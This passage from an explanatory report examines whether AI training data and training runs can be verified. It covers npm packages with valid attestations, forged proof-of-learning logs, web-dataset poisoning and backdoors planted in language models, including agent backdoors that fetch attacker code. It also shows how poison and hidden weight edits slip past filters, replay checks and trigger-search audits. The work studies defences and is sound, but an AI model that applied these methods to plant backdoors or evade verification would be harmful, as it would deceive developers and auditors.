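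This check's main limitation is that it starts too late to catch some of the attackers Dahme considers, such as a compromised labelling contractor. If the contractor flips the labels before delivery, the developer will compute the root from the flipped labels, and every later check will pass. Dahme concludes that cryptographic checks are the only reliable defence, but in his own comparison of controls he says that measuring accuracy separately for each type of vehicle would catch flipped labels. That would also catch the contractor's changes, provided the labels in the test set were correct.

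### Valid attestations on malicious packages

Many packages on npm, the registry from which JavaScript developers download code, carry an attestation, signed through Sigstore, that identifies the repository and the automated job that built them. In May and June 2026, attackers targeting npm got malicious software into official build systems before the signing step.

The first attack was on TanStack, a family of libraries for building websites. traeai's *Postmortem* (2026) reproduces the post-mortem by its maintainer, Tanner Linsley. On the morning of 11 May, the attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code on GitHub, as any outsider can. An automated job built the proposed version to measure its size, and so ran the attacker's code. That code planted files in a cache, a store of downloaded components that later jobs reuse. Two minutes after the job saved the cache, the attacker replaced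 the proposal with an empty one and closed it. This hid the earlier versions, and Linsley listed the contents of the first one among his open questions.

Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the official release job. The job loaded the poisoned cache, and the attacker's code searched the job's memory for the short-lived token that proves the job's identity to npm. The code used the token to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages directly to npm within about six minutes. These versions stole cloud and GitHub credentials from the computers of people who installed them. The attacker had no npm password and, according to the security advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (OSV, 2026), had not modified the release workflow, the file of instructions for the job.

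The packages' attestations were valid. SLSA (2026), the project that writes the specification for these attestations, confirmed in its response to the attack that they named the correct builder, repository and workflow. It disputed early reports, including one by Kurmi (2026) of the security company StepSecurity, that the attestations met the specification's Build Level 3. It said npm's attestations meet Level 2, which requires a hosted service to run the build and sign the record.

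Level 3 adds isolation, which means that one build must not be able to put false entries into another's cache, reach the platform's signing secrets or influence the environment of a later build. The TanStack attack did all three. SLSA argues that a Level 3 platform would have blocked the cache poisoning. SLSA is defending its own standard, but the argument is sound because the attack could not have reached the release job without the shared cache. SLSA also acknowledges that Level 3 does not establish that the source code or build configuration was written with good intentions.

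Every field in the attestations had the expected value, so users could not have caught the attack by reading them more carefully. The warning sign was that the malware broke TanStack's tests. This made both release jobs fail, yet new packages appeared on npm while the jobs were running. TanStack had no alert for this, and outside researchers reported the packages about half an hour after the first ones appeared. Linsley considers the broken tests lucky, because a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. The worm went on to infect more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

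Three weeks later, a variant of the same malware appeared in packages from the software company Red Hat. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the attack to a malicious code editor extension that compromised a GitHub account. On 29 May, the attacker used the account to add malicious code to 32 packages. The changes bypassed code review, according to the security company Wiz, cited in Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* (2026). Red Hat found no products that shipped with a compromised version, and closed the incident on 17 June.

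The evidence that these packages also had valid attestations comes from a security vendor's analysis, SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* (2026). The attacker created temporary branches, which are separate lines of changes within a repository, and replaced the release workflow on each of them with a malicious one under the same filename. npm checked the repository and the filename but not the branch, so it accepted the packages. SafeDep compared the attestations of a clean and a malicious version of one Red Hat package. The TanStack values come from SLSA's account:

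| Package | Repository | Workflow file | Branch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TanStack, malicious | TanStack/router | release.yml | main |
| Red Hat patch-client 4.0.3, clean | RedHatInsights/javascript-clients | ci.yml | main |
| Red Hat patch-client 4.0.4, malicious | RedHatInsights/javascript-clients | ci.yml | oidc-4d5900f3 |

A user who accepted only packages built from the main branch would have rejected the malicious Red Hat version but installed the TanStack ones.

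### The same attack on a data pipeline

An attestation shows which process ran but doesn't show that its inputs were benign. The deduplication record for the example corpus could have the right input hash, code version and operator even if an intruder had manipulated the job. Suppose the job loads a cached list of known duplicates, and an intruder edited that list before the run. The job could then drop the manufacturer's router page and keep an attacker's version from another site, and the developer's system would still sign the result.

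To make this harder, the developer can hash everything the job reads and list it as input, including caches, blocklists and the classifiers that score pages. SLSA's specification takes a similar approach to caches, ideally with each one labelled by a key computed from all its inputs. Recording a poisoned cache's hash lets investigators compare it with the hash of an earlier, good version, but doesn't make the cache safe.

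The developer can also ask an independent party to repeat the step on separate machines, which SLSA recommends for software. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, the second run should produce the same Merkle root. A difference would mean that something had interfered with one of the runs. But nobody can repeat the original crawl this way, because the web changes daily. For the raw pages, the check can go back only as far as the first root that somebody computed and kept safe.

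## Can it be shown that a model was trained on the recorded data?

A developer can keep a corpus intact, with a signed Merkle root and a trusted timestamp, and still train the model on something else. The training job reads documents from storage, groups them into batches and feeds them to the model. At any step, the operator or an intruder can add, drop or swap documents, and the corpus on disk will still match its root. Nobody can tell from reading the finished weights which documents produced them.

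The trainer may also be an outside company. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a hypothetical education start-up that pays a company to fine-tune a large model on the start-up's own texts. The company could mix in misinformation, plant a hidden behaviour or stop training early to save money, and the start-up would receive only the model's weights.

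The obvious check is to repeat the training and compare the weights. This takes as much compute as the original run, and on different hardware the weights usually won't match even if everyone is honest.

### Logs of checkpoints, and how people forged them

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed repeating only parts of the run. The trainer saves checkpoints of the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings, a list of the documents in each batch and a hash of those documents. A verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the listed batches and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Hardware introduces small differences, so the verifier accepts any result within a set distance. To save work, the verifier repeats only the intervals where the weights changed most in each pass through the data, because a forger who skipped the training would probably need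 some big jumps to reach the final weights.

Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to settle who owns a model. A thief would have the final weights but no training log, and they argued that faking one would take at least as much work as training the model.

Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, reported forging logs with less computation than that, by adjusting data points until training on them seemed to produce the desired weights. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only under certain settings, which a verifier could avoid by checking shorter stretches of training. They then produced forgeries that took much less computation and worked under the original settings too.

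A forger can exploit the verifier's tolerance for noise. If every change in a forged log is smaller than that tolerance, the comparison passes, whatever documents the log lists. Checking only the largest changes doesn't help, because a forger can compute a few large ones honestly and invent the rest. This is a serious problem for ownership disputes and a worse one for claims about training data, since the forged log can list an unobjectionable dataset that the model was never trained on. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could build a provably robust check without a better theory of how training behaves. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed robust proof-of-learning as unsolved.

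### Testing for traces of the data

A trainer who wants to hide data is harder to catch than a thief, because the thief is trying to save computation, while the trainer may be willing to use more of it on the deception than on the training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed their checks for such a trainer. They kept the log of checkpoints, made the trainer commit in advance to the random seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the data, and added a memorisation test.

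The test relies on a model predicting a document better just after training on it, an advantage that then fades. The verifier takes the model's average loss (its prediction error) on documents the model has never seen and subtracts its loss on the document being tested. If the log is accurate, this difference tends to jump at the first checkpoint after the batch containing the document.

The verifier can also use the jumps to estimate the most data the trainer could have skipped. Suppose the verifier sets a threshold so that 10% of unseen documents have a jump below it. If the trainer had skipped an entire segment of the run, about 10% of that segment's documents should fall below the threshold too. If only 1% do, the trainer skipped at most about a tenth of the segment. The verifier needs only a small sample of documents for this estimate, and the checks can add as little as 1.3% to the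 computation of the original run.

But the test cannot show whether the trainer added other data. The declared documents leave traces in the model whether or not it was also trained on a thousand undeclared ones. Choi and colleagues accept that any check that takes much less compute than retraining will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) later compared the test with their own system and found that the test could not reliably detect added text.

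Both methods are now mostly of historical interest, but nearly all later work borrows from them. *OVIG* (2026), for example, still replays parts of the run, but it compares gradients (the corrections computed at each step) and bases its tolerance on measured hardware variation. Other researchers have tried to eliminate that variation.

### Why two honest runs disagree

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the answer. For example, suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, it gets 100.4 after each addition and rounds it to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. GPUs split long sums among thousands of small processors, and different types of GPU split them differently. Over a whole training run, these rounding differences can produce visibly different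 models, even with the same data, software and seed.

Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer and an auditor both calculate with more digits than they need and then round. Their results differ in the last digits, so rounding usually makes them match. Rounding fails when a value lies near a rounding boundary, where one GPU might get 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, which round to 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded these values, and the auditor rounds them the same way. With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU trained identical models at two sizes, 23 million and 117 million weights, both tiny by current standards.

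Exact replay makes disputes easy to settle. Each side puts the hashes of its checkpoints into a Merkle tree, and if the roots differ, they work down the tree to the first checkpoint on which they disagree. If both sides had hashed all 80,957 of Open-1B's steps, this would take about 17 comparisons, and a judge would then need to recompute only one step. But the auditor has to repeat the whole run first, which may be reasonable in a lawsuit but not for routine audits. Choi and colleagues point out that a government routinely auditing this way would need as much computing power as all the AI developers combined.

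### The odds of catching a false step

A verifier who can't repeat every training step can repeat a random sample. If the verifier checks each step independently with probability p, and a replay always exposes a false step, then k false steps all go undetected with probability (1 − p)^k.

| False steps (k) | Chance that all escape, p = 1% | Chance that all escape, p = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
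| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 300 | 5% | practically zero |

Sampling therefore works very well against a trainer who cheats throughout the run but very poorly when only one step is false. The verifier would have to replay 95% of the run to have a 95% chance of catching that step. The formula also assumes that the trainer can't predict which steps the verifier will choose.

Each of Open-1B's training steps covers 4.7 million tokens, enough for about 5,000 documents from the example corpus. An attacker who needed only a few hundred planted documents could put them all in one step and face a 1% risk of detection. Doing so might weaken the attack, since memorisation fades as training continues, but sampled replay can't rule out such an attack.

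### A signed record of every step

Liu and Sharma combine random replay with a record of the entire run. A program running beside the training job writes an entry for each step. Before the step, it records hashes of the batch and fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser state (the running averages that the training algorithm uses to set the size of each weight update). After the step, it takes both fingerprints again.

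The program decides whether to replay a training step only after the step's entry is recorded, using a random number computed from the entry and a secret. The trainer therefore has to commit to a result before learning whether it will be checked. In the experiments, the program replays 1% of steps. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one and a signature from a key that the program uses only once. The fingerprints at the end of one step must also match those at the start of the next, so a trainer can't swap the weights between steps without being detected.

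Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, and a later verifier's rounding may differ slightly. Liu and Sharma instead multiply each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions and record a hash of the much smaller result. For example, if the weights are 3, 5 and 2 and the single direction is 1, 2, 4, the projection is 3 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 21. Changing any one weight changes the total. To hide an edit, the trainer has to change at least two weights so that the effects cancel, for example to 5, 4 and 2, which also gives 21. With 100 directions, a hidden edit has to change at least 101 weights in the same row.

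The protection this gives depends on the kind of cheating. Training on undeclared data normally changes the optimiser state as well as the weights, and a replay compares that state in full. For false steps of this kind, Liu and Sharma's proof gives the formula above. The proof is far weaker against a trainer who leaves the optimiser state alone and edits the weights directly, in a way the projection can't detect. A replay then catches the edit only if the single weight it compares, chosen at random, is one of those altered. If 101 weights out of two billion were altered, the chance is about one in 20 million.

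Such an edit may be hard to exploit. When Liu and Sharma used optimisation to search for harmful changes hidden in the blind spot of a model with 100 million weights, the fingerprint check still detected every altered model they reported. This result is encouraging, but it does not guarantee that the check would detect other attacks.

The batch hashes let a verifier check whether the trainer used a given passage. The program hashes every run of tokens of a fixed length, and the verifier hashes the passage the same way and looks for matches. If the record is sound, the result shows whether the passage went into the model. This handles small edits better than a Merkle proof over whole documents. If someone adds a comma to the router page, the runs that don't include the comma will still match, but a paraphrase would go undetected.

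Liu and Sharma tested the system by substituting, adding and removing training text, and it caught nearly every attack large enough to count as meaningful poisoning by the standards of earlier research. However, they spread the changes evenly over the run, which produces many false steps and makes a replayed sample more likely to include one.

For a model with 2.02 billion weights split across two GPUs, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. This setting was favourable because much of the extra copying could happen while the GPUs were exchanging data anyway. Still, earlier replay systems had not achieved overheads nearly this low for models with a billion weights.

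The low overhead depends on trusting the attestor, the part of the program that holds the secrets and signs the entries. The attestor is obfuscated but runs on the trainer's own machine, and the security argument assumes that the trainer can't copy it, alter it or imitate its behaviour. This is a strong assumption, because the trainer has months to reverse-engineer the program. The attestor also shares a Python interpreter with the trainer's code, and the paper calls the protection there "best-effort". The formal proof relies on a cryptographic link between the attestor and the rest of the program instead of on obfuscation, but the speed figures are for the obfuscated version.

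The record also begins with the starting weights, so it does not cover how those weights were trained. If a developer fine-tunes a model that someone else has already poisoned, the entries for the fine-tuning can all be correct. The verifier has a copy of the starting weights, but is no better able than anyone else to tell whether they were poisoned.

### Checking against a reference run

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on a secret program by having a second scientist do much of the checking. The first scientist posts the dataset, model design and settings to a shared ledger, then trains the model, committing a Merkle root of the checkpoints after each pass through the data. The second scientist trains a reference model to learn what gradient statistics are normal, compares the submitted statistics with those, and replays ten randomly chosen segments of 50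 steps each.

Replays accounted for nearly all of the successful detection. They caught every run in which the trainer had secretly corrupted labels or reversed the signs of gradients, because these attacks altered every step. When the trainer skipped part of the run and filled the gap with slightly altered copies of genuine statistics, none of the statistical detectors did much better than chance at telling the run from an honest one. If the trainer had invented 10% of the run, ten replays missed it in 31% to 49% of cases, depending on the type of network. The verifier would need to replay 29 segments for a 95% chance of catching it, by the same reasoning as the replay formula.

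The method takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining, which is odd for verification. Most of that time goes to the reference run; replaying ten segments takes less than 1.5 seconds. The largest model tested had about 500,000 weights. A single tampered segment would go undetected at least 88% of the time.

Hardware noise makes a tolerance necessary here too. For the image network, it reached 0.84 in one case, so the replay could miss the committed endpoint by 84% of the distance the weights had moved and still pass. One partly invented segment passed this way. The design also doesn't require each committed segment to start where the previous one ended, so a trainer could log one run and submit the model from another. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that comparing the hashes where segments meet would fix it, which is roughly what Liu and Sharma's chain does at every step.

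### Proofs without replay

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince a verifier that it carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the secret inputs. For training, those inputs can be the documents and the weights, which the verifier knows only by their hashes. The verifier doesn't need to repeat any steps, allow for noise or trust a program on the trainer's machine. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the training method stays visible, because the verifier needs to know which calculation the proof covers.

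The obstacle to using these proofs is speed. *zkDL* (2023) presented what it called the first such proof for deep-learning training, and Liu and Sharma report that it takes just under a second per update for a network of 10 million weights. Another system took 22 minutes for one batch of 16 inputs to an image network, according to Srivastava and colleagues. *OVIG* still describes these proofs as too computationally demanding for routine training of large models.

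Fine-tuning is more manageable, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls it the natural starting point. In the kind that uses the least computation, the developer freezes the large model and trains only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, so each proof has much less to cover. Akgül and colleagues built their system for this kind of fine-tuning. It ties each batch to a hashed manifest of the data and can enforce limits on how much comes from each source.

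Proving one training step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds in the paper's own measurements. A fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would therefore need two to four days of proving if the trainer generated the proofs one after another. The system then combines the proofs into one file of 4 to 6 megabytes, which anyone can check in under a fifth of a second. The calculation has to use approximations that suit the proof system, and these raised the model's perplexity by 2% to 3%, meaning it became slightly worse at predicting text.

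Trusted hardware offers a faster alternative. Some chips, including NVIDIA's H100, can run a job in a protected area and sign a statement identifying the code inside it. This slows the job somewhat, and the verifier has to trust the manufacturer and the chip. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose every guarantee if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. Akgül and colleagues add that protected hardware can't by itself establish which data the trainer used, so their system makes it an optional extra for attesting to the code and settings. If the protected code also hashed every batch it read, the signed statement could cover the data too. Liu and Sharma's attestor would arguably be safer running on such a chip than as an obfuscated program.

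### A valid proof over poisoned data

Like Open-1B's recomputable run, these methods don't assess the documents themselves. If the developer declares a poisoned page, the proof is still valid, because the model was trained on that page. The methods would protect Srivastava's start-up against a trainer who slipped in extra texts, but not against poison in the texts it had collected itself.

An auditor can instead certify how the finished model behaves, but training data can be built to defeat such an audit. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes proofs that a model reaches a stated score on inputs chosen by an auditor, and the work these proofs require doesn't grow with the length of training. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes an attack in which the trainer labels each example honestly or dishonestly depending on how close it is to the auditor's test points.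 In an experiment with neural networks, the malicious training data passed standard statistical tests comparing it with the audit data more often than honest data did.

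## Can data with a complete record still be harmful?

A developer can hash a corpus the minute it arrives, sign each later step and prove which documents went into the model, but none of this covers what happened to a page before the first hash. The malicious npm packages with valid attestations exposed the same gap in software. An attacker who gets a document into the source doesn't have to defeat any of the checks, because the developer's software will list it in the manifest and protect it from alteration like any other document.

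### Poisoning the source

When a dataset is only a list of web addresses, an attacker who buys an expired domain on the list can serve altered data to anyone who later downloads from that domain. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address. They studied lists of image addresses, which maintainers publish because copyright, privacy or storage costs keep them from distributing the images themselves. Users often download the images years after the maintainer made the list.

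At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the dataset LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served only error pages. They searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack and found none.

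Frontrunning poisoning targets sites that anyone can edit but where moderators soon undo malicious changes. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes snapshots, which began on the 1st and 20th of each month at the time of the study. The snapshot software copied articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within half an hour. If an attacker edits the article just before the software copies it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a moderator soon removes it from the live page.

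"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, based on how quickly moderators had undone past edits. Its estimates for other languages range from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits to test this, and they accept that Wikipedia's limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5%, but an attacker would need far less than that.

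Dataset maintainers have since fixed part of the problem. Six datasets now publish a SHA-256 hash of each image, and Carlini and colleagues added a hash check to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. But the check is optional, and three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect 89.5% of them. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply moderators' corrections before release. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the vulnerability, but the paper doesn't report any change to the snapshots. In May 2025, the NSA and its partners still described the snapshot times as known in advance and recommended much the same changes.

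Whether a published hash helps depends on when somebody computed it:

| What the attacker does | Does a hash check expose it? |
| --- | --- |
| Buys a domain after the maintainer hashed the image | Yes, if the user's software checks |
| Buys a domain before the maintainer hashed the image | No |
| Edits a Wikipedia article just before the snapshot | No |
| Alters a copy of the finished snapshot on a mirror site | Yes, if the user has Wikimedia's own hash |
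| Publishes a malicious page and waits for a crawler | No |

The case in the second row can easily happen. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images. A check against hashes computed from a fresh download that day would have passed anything a new owner had put there.

Strict checking also throws away a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of a dataset of 3.3 million images with the images at the same addresses in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had presumably been resized or saved in a new format. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes like these and would keep those images, but an attacker can craft a different image that also passes the check.

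The problem is worse for the text that language models learn from, because a crawl of the open web has no moderators and no original version to compare with. The NSA's guidance suggests accepting content only when it appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to poison all of them. That may work for captions of famous landmarks, but it would discard nearly every page of ordinary prose that somebody wrote only once, including the router page.

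### How few documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need to poison a fixed percentage of a model's training data. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Researchers had previously described poisoning as a percentage, which gave developers of large models some reassurance, because even 0.1% of a very large corpus is more text than most attackers could place.

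The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. The documents planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this case, the model was meant to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers also did some runs with half or double the usual amount of text, and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

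The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

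This undercuts an NSA recommendation from five months earlier, which was to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" it. Outnumbering the poison didn't help in these experiments. Training on clean data *after* the poison did help somewhat, slowly weakening a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

The researchers acknowledge the study's limits. They chose gibberish as the backdoor's output because it is easy to measure in a model that has had no further training, but it is a nuisance rather than a serious threat. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later stages that turn such a model into an assistant, or whether more complicated behaviour would take more documents. The largest training set held 260 billion tokens. The example corpus of one billion documents would hold about three and a half times as many, so applying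 the figure of 250 documents to it is a modest extrapolation.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up the open questions of whether a backdoor can survive further training and produce complex behaviour. They poisoned only the web text, then gave three small models a full course of clean further training that turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent run a command that fetches and executes the attacker's code. When the trigger was everyday text, such as a file path, the largest model (4 billion weights) ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. A rare string of symbols was a much weaker trigger, at 10.5% for the largest model.

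Those results needed far more poison than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, while the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues held about 420,000. Hu and colleagues also tried much lower rates, in single runs, and the largest model still sometimes ran the command at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. An attacker with a few hundred documents could therefore plant something considerably worse than gibberish, but it probably wouldn't work reliably.

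Clean fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor without removing it. In one test in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning cut an agent backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a model with 7 billion weights and to 49% in one with 3 billion. Reinforcement learning then raised both rates slightly.

### Looking for 250 documents in a billion

Suppose the example corpus contains 250 poisoned documents, and the developer hires people to read a random sample. As with replaying training steps, a sample that covers a fraction f of the corpus misses all 250 with probability (1 − f)^250. A sample of one million documents covers a thousandth of the corpus, and 0.999^250 is about 0.78, so the readers have about a 22% chance of getting at least one poisoned document.

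They also have to recognise it. The last column of the table assumes that a reader spots a poisoned document half the time:

| Documents read | Chance that the sample contains at least one | Chance that a reader spots at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 1 million | 22% | 12% |
| 3 million | 53% | 31% |
| 12 million | 95% | 78% |

At three minutes a document, reading 12 million would take 600,000 hours, or more than 300 working years. Even a successful search would usually find only one or two of the 250. The developer could then search for similar text, but only if the attacker had written the documents to a pattern. It is also generous to guess that a reader would recognize half of the documents Hu and colleagues used, because some read like routine technical notes.

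Comparing every document's hash with the manifest takes about half an hour of computer time. The comparison identifies all of the 250 poisoned documents if an intruder swapped them in after the developer made the manifest, but none if they were already in the corpus, because the reference copy then contains them too.

### What filters catch

Software can scan all billion documents for poisoned text, but the filters developers already run on web text were designed to remove junk. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested these filters on text from Poison Fountain, a campaign that supplies corrupted text for AI crawlers to collect. The quality classifier from DCLM, the project whose extracted text the Olmo team reused, rated 42.6% of the poisoned text good enough to keep, compared with only 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. The comparison slightly overstates the classifier's preference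 for poisoned text, because a raw crawl contains a lot of junk that any classifier should reject. Still, a filter that prefers fluent text will tend to keep poisoned text that is well written.

The same paper ran three published sets of poisoned data through the filters, along with clean versions of each. The share of documents that passed differed by at most 6.4 percentage points between the poisoned and clean versions, and in some cases more of the poisoned documents passed. One poisoned set used a rare word as its trigger. A filter based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, removed slightly more of that set than of its clean version, but the published pipelines in the test don't include that filter.

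Anomaly detection can miss poisoned data because it relies on the poison looking unusual. Security guidance often recommends it, and the NSA's does so for statistically deviant data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers hid poison in training examples offered as a way to improve a model's test scores, then used a small language model to flag the most surprising inputs. The poisoned examples looked less unusual than the clean ones. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of the clean examples, this method caught 2.8% of the poisoned ones on one dataset and none on two others.

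At the scale of the example corpus, the best of those results would mean finding 7 of the 250 poisoned documents and flagging up to 50 million harmless ones. False alarms would be a problem even for a much better detector. One that caught 99% of the poisoned documents and flagged only 0.1% of the clean ones would return about 248 poisoned documents among a million clean ones.

In the BenchDoor result, the filter ranked the poison below the clean data so consistently on two of the three datasets that reversing it would have worked fairly well. A related filter, which measured how well a partly trained model predicted each answer, separated the two almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. So the poison left a statistical trace that a defender could have used if they knew which end of the ranking to remove. But the defender has to set the filter without knowing which attack to expect, and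 an attacker who knew about the reversed filter could presumably write slightly clumsier text to evade it.

### When there is nothing to recognise

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that data can pass on a trait it doesn't mention, which they called subliminal learning. A careful reader is more likely to notice a malicious instruction than a trait passed on this way. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. An experimenter tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats and asks it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything but three-digit numbers. The experimenter then fine-tunes a "student" model on the remaining lists, and the student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

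The effect occurs only under fairly specific conditions. In the original experiments, the teacher and student had to start from the same model or a close relative. Nief and colleagues found that the effect appeared when they trained only an adapter, most strongly at intermediate adapter sizes, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The student's standing instructions also had to be the same during testing as during fine-tuning. In one case, a model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning and 50.4% afterwards, but only 12.9% when the experimenters removed those instructions.

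Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is a fragile artefact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites two other groups that found it brittle. "Artefact" may be too strong, though, because Nief and colleagues worked with small open models, while Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models. Cloud and colleagues used a fine-tuning service whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose.

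Filtering the content doesn't help much when the conditions for transfer are met. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight new tasks it tried, even after a keyword filter and a language model had both removed references to the trait. It also reports that its method can identify and block the transfer without harming the student's performance. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the trait passed through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. A preference for dolphins rose by about 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18 when it contradicted the preference. Data attribution, which tries to trace a model's behaviour to individual training examples, doesn't reliably filter out the effect either, according to *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026).

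Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed in *Phantom Transfer* that the most reassuring condition, that teacher and student must be related, does not always hold. They told a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, had it write short answers to everyday questions, and filtered out every visible reference to the target. Models from several other families still picked up the preference, though unevenly. One student named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 96% of answers after training on pro-Reagan data, but named Catholicism in only 12% after training on pro-Catholicism data.

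None of the 11 defences tried on the data stopped the attack consistently. One used a language model that knew the target and exactly how the attack worked, and another used a different model to rewrite every answer. Even a classifier trained on labelled samples of the poison picked the right one of five categories only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

This attack needs a large share of the data to be poisoned. Its success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the number, so 2,000 in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000. Most of the experiments used sets that were entirely poisoned. A supplier who writes most of a developer's fine-tuning data could carry out this attack, unlike a stranger who plants a few hundred web pages.

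Provenance is therefore more useful here than inspection. If the record names the model that wrote each example, a developer who later distrusts that model can remove everything it wrote. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* also suggests testing the generating model for unwanted traits. But in most of these experiments, that model was an ordinary one with an extra instruction, and testing it without the instruction would not have revealed the traits. So the record also has to include the full prompt, which an attacker supplying the data would have a strong reason to falsify.

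### Testing the model instead

If nobody can find the poisoned data, a developer can look for its effects in the finished model. This works well when the damage shows up on ordinary inputs, as it did when Dahme relabelled trucks as cars.

A backdoor doesn't noticeably change a model's performance until somebody supplies the trigger. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on a set of standard tests after the web-text stage, against 58.3% for a clean one. On a standard set of ordinary requests, the finished agents never ran the attacker's command. The NSA's guidance advises operators to suspect an attack when a model's performance changes abruptly, but a developer watching these models would have seen no such change.

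Auditors can also search for the string that triggers a backdoor. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a set of deliberately poisoned models for testing such searches when the training data is no longer available. One method tries a list of candidate strings and ranks them by how often each sets off the bad behaviour. It found the trigger in every model where the backdoor worked. Three other, more sophisticated methods use the model's gradients to construct a likely string, and none of them ever found the trigger. They produced strings that made the model misbehave for unrelated reasons, so an auditor could easily have mistaken a general weakness for the planted one.

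The successful method works only if the trigger is on the list and the auditor knows what bad behaviour to measure. Both assumptions are reasonable in a benchmark, but after a real attack the auditor may know neither the trigger nor the behaviour, and a trigger made of everyday text could be almost anything. Draganov and colleagues tried a broader approach, in which one language model questioned the suspect model at length and another judged the answers. Their audits sometimes detected an attack, but did worse when the planted preference appeared only after a password.

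## Can a backup prove that data is clean?

A developer who can't detect poison from the documents or the finished model can still compare the data with an older copy. This doesn't require knowing what poison looks like, but whether the result reveals anything about harm depends on what was in the older copy.

### What a backup is good for

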